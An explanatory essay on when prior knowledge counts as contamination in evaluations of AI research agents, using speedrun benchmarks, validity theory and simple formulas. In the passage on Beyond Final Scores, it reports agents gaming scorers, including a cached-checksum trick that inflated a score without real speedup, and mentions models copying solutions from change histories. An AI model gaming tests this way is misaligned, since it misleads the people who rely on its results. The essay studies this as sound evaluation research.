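# When prior knowledge counts as contamination in evaluations of AI research ability

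## AI research evaluations and what contamination usually means

An AI research evaluation tests how well an AI system does machine learning research or engineering. Researchers and AI companies run these tests mainly to find out how far AI could speed up, or take over, the work of building better AI. The system gets a problem, a computer and some hours or days to work, and its score depends on how well its solution performs when someone runs it.

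The system under test is an agent, an AI model with tools that let it write code, run experiments and act on the results over many steps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it chooses the next action itself, at least within one stage of the research. A chatbot that a person prompts through every step is therefore not an agent.

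Besides the agent, an evaluation needs a task, a budget of computing time and a rule for scoring. Most also have a baseline, the starting solution that the agent has to improve. The NanoGPT speedrun shows how these fit together. It is a public competition to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 chips, and since mid-2024 its contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the steps between records into tasks. The agent starts from the training script of one record, which is the baseline, and tries to match the speed of the next, with at most 20 hours of running time. Its score is the share of the human improvement that it recovers:

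(baseline time − agent's time) ÷ (baseline time − next record's time)

If the old record took ten minutes, the next one eight, and the agent reaches nine, the score is 0.5. Without hints, none of the agents in that study averaged more than 0.2.

Budgets and points of comparison vary a lot. AIRS-Bench, as described in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), gives agents a dataset and 24 hours on one H200 chip, but no baseline code. *RE-Bench* sets seven open-ended engineering problems and compares agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. At the expensive end, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, started agents from the script behind a speedrun record of 85.56 seconds, gave them 32 H100 chips and spent up to $10,000 on a single run. The two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made the script about 1.5 percent and 1 percent faster.

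### An example: cutting the training time

Suppose an agent receives a script that trains a small language model to a fixed quality in 27 minutes. It has one machine and one day to make the script faster. The script uses a standard optimizer, the rule for updating the model's parameters after each batch of text. The agent swaps in a newer optimizer, retunes a few settings and fixes the bugs this causes. The new script takes 20 minutes, a speedup of 1.35 times. Nobody mentions the new optimizer during the test. The agent knows of it from a public paper in its training data. Using something learned in training, rather than working it out during the test, is called recall.

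The case is invented, but its numbers are realistic. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that their optimizer improved the speed record for a model of this size by the same factor of 1.35. Muon came out of the NanoGPT competition itself. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), Muon optimizes the model's internal layers and leaves the input and output to Adam, the optimizer that had dominated for a decade. Muon has since proved useful for much larger models.

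Something close to the example also happened in 2026, in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*. The company ran two agents on a track of the competition where contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and try to use as few training steps as possible. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 hours, the agents had reached 2,930 and 2,950 steps, against a human record of 2,990, largely by stacking and tuning optimizer variants that human contributors had made public. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and the agents could not improve on the baseline. Unlike in the example, these agents could also read contributors' latest proposals online while they worked, so they looked up some of what they used rather than recalling it.

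### Contamination in the ordinary sense

When an agent scores well by using something from its training data, people are likely to think of contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) defines contamination as "the unintended overlap between training and test datasets". The clearest case is an exact copy of a test question in the training text, perhaps with its answer. Some definitions are broader, and the broadest of the three levels in *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) includes training data from roughly the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of the same benchmark.

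People read a model's score on an ordinary test as an estimate of how it will do on problems it has not seen. If the model has already seen the test problems, the estimate is too high, and people can't tell from the score by how much.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a prominent case of this. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of a reported issue and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. Almost every leading developer quoted the score. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had assembled the set in 2024, stopped reporting it and urged other developers to stop as well.

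One reason had nothing to do with contamination. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries, and at least 59.4 percent turned out to have serious faults, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. (These were problems picked for their difficulty, so the figure does not hold for the whole set. It comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the 500.)

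The other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem text did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the project introducing such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or the wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID.

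The two faults make each other worse. When a test requires a detail that the problem text omits, a model that remembers the original fix passes, while an equally able model that doesn't remember it fails. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training. The evidence for exposure is strong, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points of the score it accounts for.

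Removing copies from the training data, the natural remedy, misses most of the problem if Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) are right in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They studied semantic duplicates, which are training items that share the core logic of a test item but not its wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They looked for these in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose makers publish that data. They searched all of the data from the later stages of training and a 1 percent sample of the earlier text, about 260 gigabytes, for the closest matches to each test item, and had another model judge whether the matches were real duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of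 short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates.

To measure the effect, they trained models on duplicates of one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and tested them on both halves. Olmo 3's accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent, and it rose as much on the held-out half, whose duplicates were left out of training. Training on texts that resembled the test items without duplicating them produced almost no change. They then ran a more realistic version, mixing the duplicates into ordinary training data at their estimate of the natural rate, four duplicates of each test item per 10,000 examples. Three models trained this way scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-out half than versions trained on clean data.

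That last figure probably overstates the effect in practice. All 125 test items in the first half had duplicates at once, so duplicates made up 5 percent of the training data, and for Olmo 3 part of the gap came from the clean version getting worse. Semantic duplicates barely helped on a set of logic puzzles. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on MBPP and also on a different programming benchmark, where it went from 55 to 67 percent, which looks more like learning to program than learning the test.

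### The answer, the method and the field

Quite different things in an agent's training data can account for its score on an AI research evaluation, and the word "contamination" is used for all of them.

It may have seen the answer to this very task. In the training-time example, somebody might have posted a 20-minute version of the same script, and the agent might reproduce it. This is answer exposure: having seen the solution to the test task itself, and not only methods that help with it. The ordinary definition covers it without strain. METR found contamination of the training data in runs that began from an old speedrun record, one that took five minutes, since later and faster records had long been public. Exposure can also happen during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis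 dropped SWE-Bench Pro, the test that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, because some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories. (OpenAI has since withdrawn the recommendation too, in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on the ground that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.)

A model's training data contains little or nothing from after a date called its knowledge cutoff, so a solution that first appeared later is unlikely to be in that data. This is one reason to start from a recent record, as METR did with one from March 2026. But a recent record already includes improvements by other agents, which leaves less for the next agent to find.

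General knowledge of the field is at the other extreme, and hardly anyone would call it contamination. It includes knowing how to write training code, what a learning rate does, and why results vary between runs. Every human expert in RE-Bench had the same sort of knowledge, and an agent without it could not begin the task.

The optimizer in the example falls between these. It is a published method, a technique from public papers, code or posts that people can apply to many problems. An agent that knows of such methods still has to pick one that works and then make it work in the script at hand. Picking one is hard because the literature is full of proposed replacements for Adam, which one researcher quoted by the Simons Foundation calls a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". The agents of 2025 often failed to make the method work. When Zhao and colleagues gave them pseudocode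 of the exact change behind the next record, the best still recovered only around 40 percent of the speedup. One record relied on FlexAttention, a software module that may have appeared after the models' knowledge cutoff. Adding an explanation of the module to the prompt lowered the scores slightly.

Read strictly, the ordinary definition of contamination does not cover a published method. The test consists of a script and a target, and a paper about an optimizer is a copy of neither. Under broader definitions, the paper could count. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if it supplies the insight that solves the test problem, and the optimizer paper supplied most of the insight behind the drop from 27 minutes to 20. Their definition suits puzzles and programming exercises, where an item has one core idea and the test is whether the model can find it. It is much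 less clear whether the definition suits an engineering task, where finding a good idea in the literature is a normal part of the work.

Whether a training text counts as contamination depends on the task. A description of Muon is a published method for an agent that has to speed up some other training script, but it is the answer for an agent that has to reproduce the speedrun record in which Muon first appeared.

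The usual reason for worrying about contamination doesn't settle the question either. A remembered bug fix spoils the score because it won't help with the next bug. But a good optimizer may well help with the next training script, and human contestants borrow in the same way. METR found that the early speedrun records overwhelmingly imported or adapted known techniques. Still, a person who took the 1.35 as a sign that the agent can invent optimizers would be badly misled, so whether prior knowledge counts as contamination seems to depend on what the score is meant to be evidence for.

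Such cases are the norm. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by research agents and found that agents make progress mainly by combining established techniques. Most scores on AI research evaluations therefore raise the same question as the optimizer example, which is whether the agent's prior knowledge counts as skill or as contamination.

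## Stating the claim before deciding what counts as contamination

People who design tests for students and job applicants have faced the same problem for decades, and most of them now start by stating the claim they want a score to support. They see a score as evidence that can be good for one claim and poor for another, so they don't call the score itself valid or invalid. The psychologist Samuel Messick writes in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of the meaning that people give the scores.

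The intended claim is the statement about the world that someone uses a score to support. Two kinds of claim matter most for AI research evaluations. A speedup claim is that a score predicts how much the system would speed up real AI research. A discovery claim is that a score shows the system can find methods nobody had given it. The result from the agent that sped up its training script with a remembered optimizer is some evidence for a speedup claim but none for a discovery claim.

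### When familiarity is irrelevant

Messick describes two ways a test can fail to support a claim about an ability. The test may leave out part of the ability, or the scores may depend on something besides the ability, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. (A construct is an ability or trait that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning.) This variance can lower scores, as when a test of subject knowledge uses such difficult prose that poor readers miss questions they could have answered. It can also raise them, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, or a musician in a sight-reading exam gets a piece they have practised for months. The musician's score then overstates their sight-reading ability, even if they played the piece well.

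But suppose the examiner only wants to predict how people will do at a later task that takes reading skill as well as subject knowledge. Messick points out that the difficult prose is then relevant, because differences in reading skill help the prediction. The change in the claim makes the prose relevant, even though the questions and scores are the same.

Whether knowledge of published methods counts as contamination also depends on the claim. Knowing about optimizers is part of the ability that a speedup claim describes, but it can raise a score meant to show discovery without making the system any better at discovery. Contamination in this sense is knowledge that raises a score without raising the ability the intended claim is about, which differs from the ordinary definition. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) takes the same position on AI benchmarks generally,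 treating prior access to information as contamination when it lets a system reach the score "by a route other than the capability claimed".

Some cases are still hard to judge under this definition. Messick himself calls what counts as irrelevant a "tricky and contentious issue", especially in tests of complex performance. For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers' standards include it in a broader ability called "mathematical power". AI research evaluations also test complex performance, and "research ability" is at least as open to interpretation as "mathematical power".

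One way to make such disputes manageable is to write out the reasoning from score to claim and check it step by step. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed this because the literature had much more to say about how to collect evidence than about which evidence a given case needs. For the optimizer example, the argument for a speedup claim might run as follows:

1. The agent made this script 1.35 times faster.
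2. It would do about as well on other training scripts of this kind.
3. It would also do well on the code that AI researchers actually work with.
4. Those researchers would therefore finish their work sooner.

Recall alone invalidates none of these steps, though the later ones need evidence that the test doesn't provide. The argument for a discovery claim has a different second step, which is that the agent worked out the method during the test. That step is false in the example, so the argument fails, and evidence about other scripts can't make up for that.

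Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. They distinguish claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, from claims about a construct. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, which is a criterion. It is much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning, a construct that includes a good deal that olympiad problems don't test.

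Under this division, a speedup claim is about a criterion. Someone could measure the speedup directly, though slowly, by timing research teams with and without the system, so the claim mainly needs evidence that the score predicts that result. A discovery claim is about a construct, the ability to find new methods, and it needs evidence that the test measures this ability rather than mostly something else, such as memory. Salaudeen and colleagues raise this doubt about GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. High accuracy might come from scientific reasoning or from specialised knowledge and memorization, and the evidence in the GPQA paper does not settle which. They also insist that a score that can't support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. This matters here because people who find contamination often want to discard the whole result.

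The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2026) makes a fair complaint about this approach in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He argues that Messick and Kane tell people to check the inferences they draw from a score but give little help in working out what the ability is. He prefers an older proposal, in which an ability gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other abilities and to observable results. For discovery, that would mean saying in advance which other scores should rise with a discovery score and which should not. One might expect a real discovery test to predict success on open problems better than a quiz on the machine learning literature does. If the quiz predicted the test scores almost perfectly, that would cast doubt on the claim that the test measures discovery. I don't think this undermines the practice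 of starting from the claim, but it does show that the claim has to do more than name the ability.

### How many benchmarks justify their claim

Many benchmark authors skip this step. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences and narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 expert reviewers then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring rules it used, and how its authors interpreted the results.

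Only 53.4 percent of the papers, or about 238, offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and even a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better counted as evidence. More of the papers, 78.2 percent, defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just under a third, 31.2 percent, compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is the sort of evidence a speedup claim would need.

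These figures are somewhat rough. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so the shares may differ for evaluations that companies and nonprofits publish themselves, including some of the best-known tests of AI research ability. Still, the errors would have to be very large for the true figure to be at an acceptable level rather than near 53 percent.

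Bean and colleagues advise authors checking for contamination to look for memorized partial answers and closely related material as well as copies of the test, because for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. This reasoning applies to discovery but much less to a forecast of how fast work will go, since a researcher who needs a working optimizer may not care whether the agent remembered it or invented it.

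They also treat the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, and warn that a convenient sample can mislead. Their example is a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score would not predict how it handles large numbers. An AI research evaluation can mislead in the same way if it contains too many tasks that a published method will solve.

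### How the task mix distorts a score

The size of that error is easy to work out under simple assumptions. Divide research tasks into those for which a usable published method exists and those for which none does. The task mix is the share of tasks with such a method, and it can differ between the test and the work that the claim is about. Four numbers are enough:

- a is the agent's average score on tasks with a usable published method.
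- b is its average score on tasks without one.
- q is the share of tasks in the test that have such a method.
- r is the share of tasks in the work that have one.

Assume for now that a and b carry over, so that the agent does as well on each kind of task in the work as it did in the test. Then:

test score = qa + (1 − q)b

right figure for the work = ra + (1 − r)b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the amount by which the test overstates:

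overstatement = (q − r)(a − b)

In this invented example, an agent averages 0.70 on tasks with a published method and 0.25 on tasks without one, and 90 percent of the test tasks have a published method. Its test score is 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.655. If only 40 percent of the tasks in real research have a usable published method, the right figure for a speedup claim is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.43, so the test score is 0.225 too high. A discovery claim concerns only work that no published method will do (leaving aside what counts as new), so the right figure is 0.25 and the test score is 0.405 too high.

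| Share of the work with a published method (r) | Right figure | Overstatement by the test score of 0.655 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discovery claim) | 0.25 | 0.405 |
| 0.4 (speedup claim in the illustration) | 0.43 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 (same mix as the test) | 0.655 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −0.045 |

The same score can therefore be exactly right for one claim and more than double the correct value for another. In the third row, most of the agent's score may come from recall, but the score is still accurate because recall would help just as often in the work. There is also no overstatement when a equals b, meaning that published methods don't help.

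In the last row, the gap changes sign because the test understates the agent's performance. This happens whenever r exceeds q, provided the agent does better on tasks with a published method. The gap in that row is small, but it can be larger. Suppose the test's designers are so worried about contamination that they fill the test with problems nobody has solved, and q falls to 0.2. The same agent now scores 0.34, but the right figure for work with r at 0.4 is still 0.43. Prime Intellect's speedrun agents were an extreme case. Anyone who judged their usefulness only by the run with the novelty check would have missed that they could beat the human record.

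The task mix can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose a second agent averages 0.60 on tasks with a published method and 0.40 on tasks without one. On the test, where q is 0.9, it scores 0.58, below the first agent's 0.655. On work where r is 0.4, it scores 0.48, above the first agent's 0.43. The two agents tie when r is 0.6, so a lab that picks its agent from the leaderboard may pick the wrong one if less than 60 percent of its work has a published method.

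These results depend heavily on the assumption that a and b carry over, and answer exposure is an obvious way for it to fail. Suppose an agent has seen some of the solutions and averages 0.80 on the test tasks with a published method, but would average only 0.70 on such tasks in real work. The test score rises to 0.745, and the overstatement grows by q times the difference, or 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, to 0.315 for the speedup claim and 0.495 for the discovery claim. The increase is the same for both claims because remembering the solution to a test task helps with neither other people's research tasks nor new discoveries. The effect of knowing published methods on the error, by contrast, depends on r and therefore on the claim.

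A test with q at 0.9 also contains very little evidence about b. If it has 20 tasks, only two of them test discovery, and a lucky run on one could change the estimate of b a lot. Authors who want to make a claim about discovery need more tasks without published methods. Subtracting a correction from a score that mostly reflects tasks with published methods won't make up for the shortage.

### Modest claims and borrowed scores

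If contamination is defined relative to a claim, authors seem to have an easy way to excuse it. Suppose they learn that the solutions to half their tasks were in the training data. They could drop the claim that the agent can do research and say only that it performs well on this set of public tasks. The leak would then no longer count as contamination under the definition above, though neither the test nor the agent has improved.

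Limiting the claim to a list of public tasks does excuse the leaked solutions, but the authors lose nearly everything they wanted. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, notes that ambitious claims are harder to support than modest ones but tend to be more useful. People run AI research evaluations to learn about research, and they can't learn anything about it from a claim that covers only those tasks. If the authors claim anything about work outside the list, even a cautious speedup, the leaked solutions count against them again, as the extra 0.09 does in the example.

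Authors can still wait until they know what leaked and then choose the most impressive claim the results still support. The remedy is to state the claim before scoring. Angulo and colleagues recommend something similar for a subtle kind of contamination, in which a model has seen the pattern behind the test items but not the items themselves. Before scoring, the evaluator chooses a set of changes that don't affect the ability being tested, such as new names or different numbers, and then reports the score with and without them. For an AI research evaluation, the equivalent would be to write down the claim, an estimate of r, and a list of which tasks have a usable published method before the agent runs.

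A harder objection is that even when authors state a careful claim, other people may use the score for something else. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of Anthropic presenting GPQA accuracy as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. They also note that the EU's AI Act mentions benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, so a regulator may rely on a score for a purpose its authors did not intend. If contamination depends on the claim, a score can be clean when published and contaminated a month later, when a newspaper reports it as proof that AI can invent algorithms.

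I think that result is correct, though it sounds odd. The newspaper has made a new claim and is responsible for defending it. As Salaudeen and colleagues write, "Validity cannot be outsourced." Kane points out that showing an interpretation of a score to be sound does not show that a further use of the score is sound, and that the failure of a use need not discredit the underlying interpretation. So a speedup claim can still hold when a discovery claim based on the same test fails.

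Whoever makes the new claim often lacks the information to defend it. A reporter or regulator who sees only 0.655 cannot derive 0.25 from it. If a, b and q were published separately, anyone could put in their own r and do the calculation in a minute. Authors who expect others to cite their score can therefore help a lot by publishing these values, along with a one-sentence warning against the most tempting misreading.

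Not everything a later user needs can come from the benchmark's authors. An agent with web access may look up a solution in one run and not in another, and Angulo and colleagues argue that only the people who report the score can record this. They propose a short form to go with every published score, on which "unknown" is an acceptable answer. Current reporting falls well short of that. In their audit of 41 documents, 13 percent stated how much effort and computing the evaluators had spent on getting good performance out of the model, and none addressed all five of the kinds of contamination that they distinguish. (The two outside coders often disagreed about when an item on the form applied at all, so the percentages are approximate.)

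### Counting any exposure as contamination

The rival view is that a test is contaminated if the model has seen test material, whatever anyone wants to conclude from the score. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) defines contamination as any breach of the control over datasets that an experiment requires, and holds that training a model on the labelled test portion of a benchmark completely invalidates the experiment. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts exposure into four levels of rising severity: content derived from the benchmark, information about the benchmark, the test items without their answers, and the items with answers.

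Counting any prior exposure to test items as contamination has several advantages. People can check for exposure without first agreeing on what the score is for, so two laboratories with opposite views about AI progress can search the same training data for the same test items and get the same result. Benchmark designers can't dismiss a match by restating what they meant to measure. A simple rule is also easier to enforce than one that needs an argument each time, which matters when the people who report scores also sell the models. For ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, where nearly everyone wants to know how a model does on unseen questions, the rule is right almost every time.

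Its main advantage is smaller than it looks, though. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the usual check, which searches the training data for strings of text from the test. Most leading developers don't release their training data, so outsiders can't run this check on their models. Exposure is also easiest to establish at the top level, where the model has seen test items together with their answers, and those cases already count as contamination under claim-relative accounts. It is hardest to establish at the bottom level, which covers derived and related content, and the dispute over published methods is about content at that level.

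Somebody also has to decide how close a match counts as contamination. *DCR* (2025) gives a formula in which contamination means that the similarity between a training item and a test item reaches a threshold, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) uses a very broad definition, which covers any related information the model has met that is enough to point it toward the correct answer. Under that definition, the optimizer paper counts as contamination, but every human expert in the comparison group would count as contaminated too. A narrow definition would not count the paper, even when somebody is using the score to claim that the agent invents optimizers. People have to consider what the score is for to choose between the two definitions, although the rule was supposed to let them avoid that question.

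Exposure is also a poor guide to how inaccurate a score is. The 2023 open-source report found that models don't always do better on test items they have seen. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) therefore judges overlap by the associated gain in performance. On three mathematics and programming benchmarks, it found no overlap with the Pile, a public collection of training text, that raised scores. Scores can also rise without exposure to the test. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that for GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, training data from the same field as the test often helped as much as the test data itself.

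Even under strict accounts of exposure, the same score from the same model can support one claim but not another. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* considers a model that has seen the training portion of a benchmark but not the test portion. It concludes that the model can still be compared fairly with others developed on the same training portion, but any claim that it solved the task with no examples, or only a few, is invalid.

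The strict rule is right that facts about exposure should be recorded separately from anyone's conclusions. In the optimizer example, the record might state that the training data included the paper on the optimizer but no 20-minute version of the script. People who disagree about whether the score is contaminated could still agree on both facts, and each could then work out what those facts mean for the claim.

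## Judging a forecast of faster AI research

A forecast of how much AI will speed up research should normally count recalled methods, because much of that research involves applying methods others have published. Researchers who want a faster training run read about what has worked elsewhere, try a few candidates and tune the best one. If an agent does this faster, the project finishes sooner, wherever the agent got the idea. A test that bans published methods leaves out the work where the agent may help most, so a forecast based on it would underestimate the speedup.

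Human experts rely on the literature as heavily as AI models do. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford to attempt eight AI research tasks. An AI model with web access labelled each final submission by how it used published work. Twenty percent followed an existing recipe and adjusted its settings, 72 percent combined published components, and 8 percent changed the structure of a component. None of these submissions, and none of 540 final submissions by AI models, contained a component that was missing from the literature.

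The design pushed the experts toward known methods to some extent. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reviewing the field beforehand, then allowed only 40 hours of computing on one chip. For projects of a few days, a ban on known methods would have disqualified every expert submission, although researchers do invent things over several years.

*Beyond Final Scores* found the same pattern in a larger set of agent runs. The study gave seven models 36 tasks, from writing fast code for graphics chips to developing models, with 2 to 12 hours per attempt. Each model tried each task three times, and the researchers kept the best attempt, for a total of 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the code before and after each attempt, read the agent's journal and put each solution into one of eight categories. In the largest category, with 111 solutions (44 percent), the agent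 added several known optimizations to a standard approach. The researchers checked by hand the solutions that Opus 4.8 had proposed as novel and agreed on only three, all of which used familiar components. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a sequence by estimating how things move between frames. The researchers didn't check the other solutions for novelty, so they may have missed a few.

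Another 16 solutions exploited shortcuts in the scoring, which are useless outside the test. Agents can also carry such shortcuts from one task to another. In a separate experiment, agents wrote down lessons from one task and used them on the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried over the trick of computing a checksum during the warm-up and returning the stored result in the timed part. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the calculation was no faster, so the trick counts as contamination even for a speedup claim. Claude Opus 4.7 made a mistake that didn't exploit the scoring: it spent six rounds storing results for reuse on inputs that rarely repeated. The score needs no correction for bad habits like this, because they waste time in real work too and it already reflects them.

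### Looking things up during the test

An agent with web access can look up an optimizer instead of recalling it. A speedup forecast should treat lookup and recall alike, since researchers also have the web. But if the agent finds the solution to the test task, that counts as contamination.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied how often this happens. They looked for three kinds of leak as search agents, mainly Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, answered six sets of medical questions. In the mildest, the search results include web addresses that point to the benchmark. In the next, the agent opens a page with the wording of the question, or the article it is based on, but no answer. In the worst, the page has both the question and the answer.

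The most exposed set was MedMCQA, where the agent found the answer to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24 percent. Among the questions where the search turned up benchmark addresses, accuracy was 98 percent if the agent found the answer, 62 percent if it found only the wording or source, and 84 percent if it found neither. Reading the source of a question is unlikely to make an agent worse, so the questions in the 62 percent group were probably harder. That casts some doubt on the comparison, which assumes that the groups are equally difficult.

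Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. Overall, web search raised accuracy on those questions from 15.4 to 24.8 percent. Even if the 4 percent means percentage points, leaks account for less than half of that gain. The rest presumably came from looking up medical facts.

None of these questions involved AI research, so the 4 percent is weak evidence of how much leaks inflate scores in that field. The distinction between method and answer also applies there, and an evaluator who records every page the agent opens can later sort the pages into those that describe a method and those that give the answer.

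Wang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, among other precautions. For a speedup claim, private tasks work better than cutting off the web entirely, which removes the papers along with the answers. Jaffe and Sherburn let both agents and experts use the internet, but wrote their tasks from scratch and never released them, so there were no solutions to find online.

### When recall misleads the forecast

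Counting recalled methods gives a good forecast only if four conditions hold:

- The agent knew a method and not the answer.
- The task mix in the test resembles the task mix in the work.
- The baseline already contains what a competent laboratory uses.
- The useful knowledge is public.

An agent that has seen the answer to a test task will do worse on the next task, whose answer nobody has posted. Keeping test tasks private mostly prevents this problem, but designers can be too cautious. TasteVal also excludes tasks where an agent could score well by slightly changing a solution to a similar problem. Real research includes some of these easy tasks, so excluding them may make the agent look less useful than it is.

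As worked out earlier, a mismatch in the task mix distorts the forecast by (q − r)(a − b). Evaluations are prone to this mismatch because their designers need tasks that a program can score quickly, and such tasks may suit known methods unusually well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents perform poorly on research without a clear target to score, and calls this an unresolved bottleneck.

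The mix of tasks can also differ from the work a laboratory does. Of the 36 tasks in *Beyond Final Scores*, only seven involve developing models, while ten are puzzles and challenges, on which all the agents did well. Four involve low-level code for graphics chips, where scores were lower and the models differed most. A laboratory that spends half its time on such code should not expect the average result. If the paper includes scores by category, the laboratory could take a few minutes to weight them by the hours it spends on each kind of work.

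The baseline is easier to overlook. A recalled trick that cuts 20 percent from the running time of an old script saves no time at a laboratory that already uses it. In the running example, if a laboratory adopted the newer optimizer last year, its script already takes 20 minutes and the agent's knowledge doesn't help.

Benchmark designers often choose a weak baseline to leave room for improvement. Every task in *Beyond Final Scores* starts from a working but "deliberately suboptimal" version, and the score depends on progress from there toward an expert's solution. Suppose the starting script takes 60 minutes, the expert's takes 20, and the agent's takes 27. On a simple linear scale, the agent scores (60 − 27) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.825. But a laboratory whose own script takes 25 minutes would lose time by switching to the agent's.

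An agent may gain much less over a strong baseline. The best agent in METR's speedrun test gained only about 1.5 percent. That figure would understate the gain in most research, because few research scripts have been tuned by dozens of competitors. New projects often begin with untuned code, where a remembered trick does save time. The baseline should therefore resemble the code that the researchers start from. If that code is unknown, evaluators can add the agent's change to the best public version and check whether any of the gain remains.

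Each trick also improves results only once, because it becomes part of the baseline as soon as the laboratory adopts it. A high score against a weak baseline may therefore predict a one-time gain rather than the lasting increase in speed that the forecast is about.

The last condition fails when laboratories keep their best methods secret. A model trained on public text cannot recall those methods or the internal tools that go with them, so an agent that does well with public software may do worse inside a company.

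It is hard to say how much worse, because the agent can read internal code and documents while it works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) relays staff reports that coding agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments had seen attendance fall, and one had stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that agents can handle systems that public text doesn't describe. Outside evaluators could test this by giving an agent an unfamiliar codebase and its documentation.

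### From task results to an overall speedup

Even a score that meets all four conditions is not yet a forecast. Suppose agents make a share f of researchers' working hours go s times faster and leave the rest unchanged. Work that used to take one hour now takes (1 − f) + f/s hours, so:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that can run only partly in parallel. The table gives some values, including the upper limit of 1 ÷ (1 − f), reached if the agents finish their share instantly.

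| Share of hours sped up (f) | Overall speedup if s = 5 | Overall speedup if s = 10 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |

If an agent speeds up a fraction f = 0.3 of the work by a factor of s = 5, the overall speedup is 1.32. Doubling s raises it only to 1.37, while doubling f raises it to 1.92. If the agent's speedups come from known methods, misjudging how much of the work those methods can speed up can matter far more than misjudging how well the agent applies them.

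Misjudging recall in either direction distorts the forecast. A forecaster who sees that 90 percent of the test tasks have a published method, and assumes the same share for real work, will predict a 3.57-fold speedup when the right figure may be 1.92 or 1.32. If the forecaster instead bans known methods from the test and finds that the agent is no help without them, the forecast will be 1, meaning no speedup.

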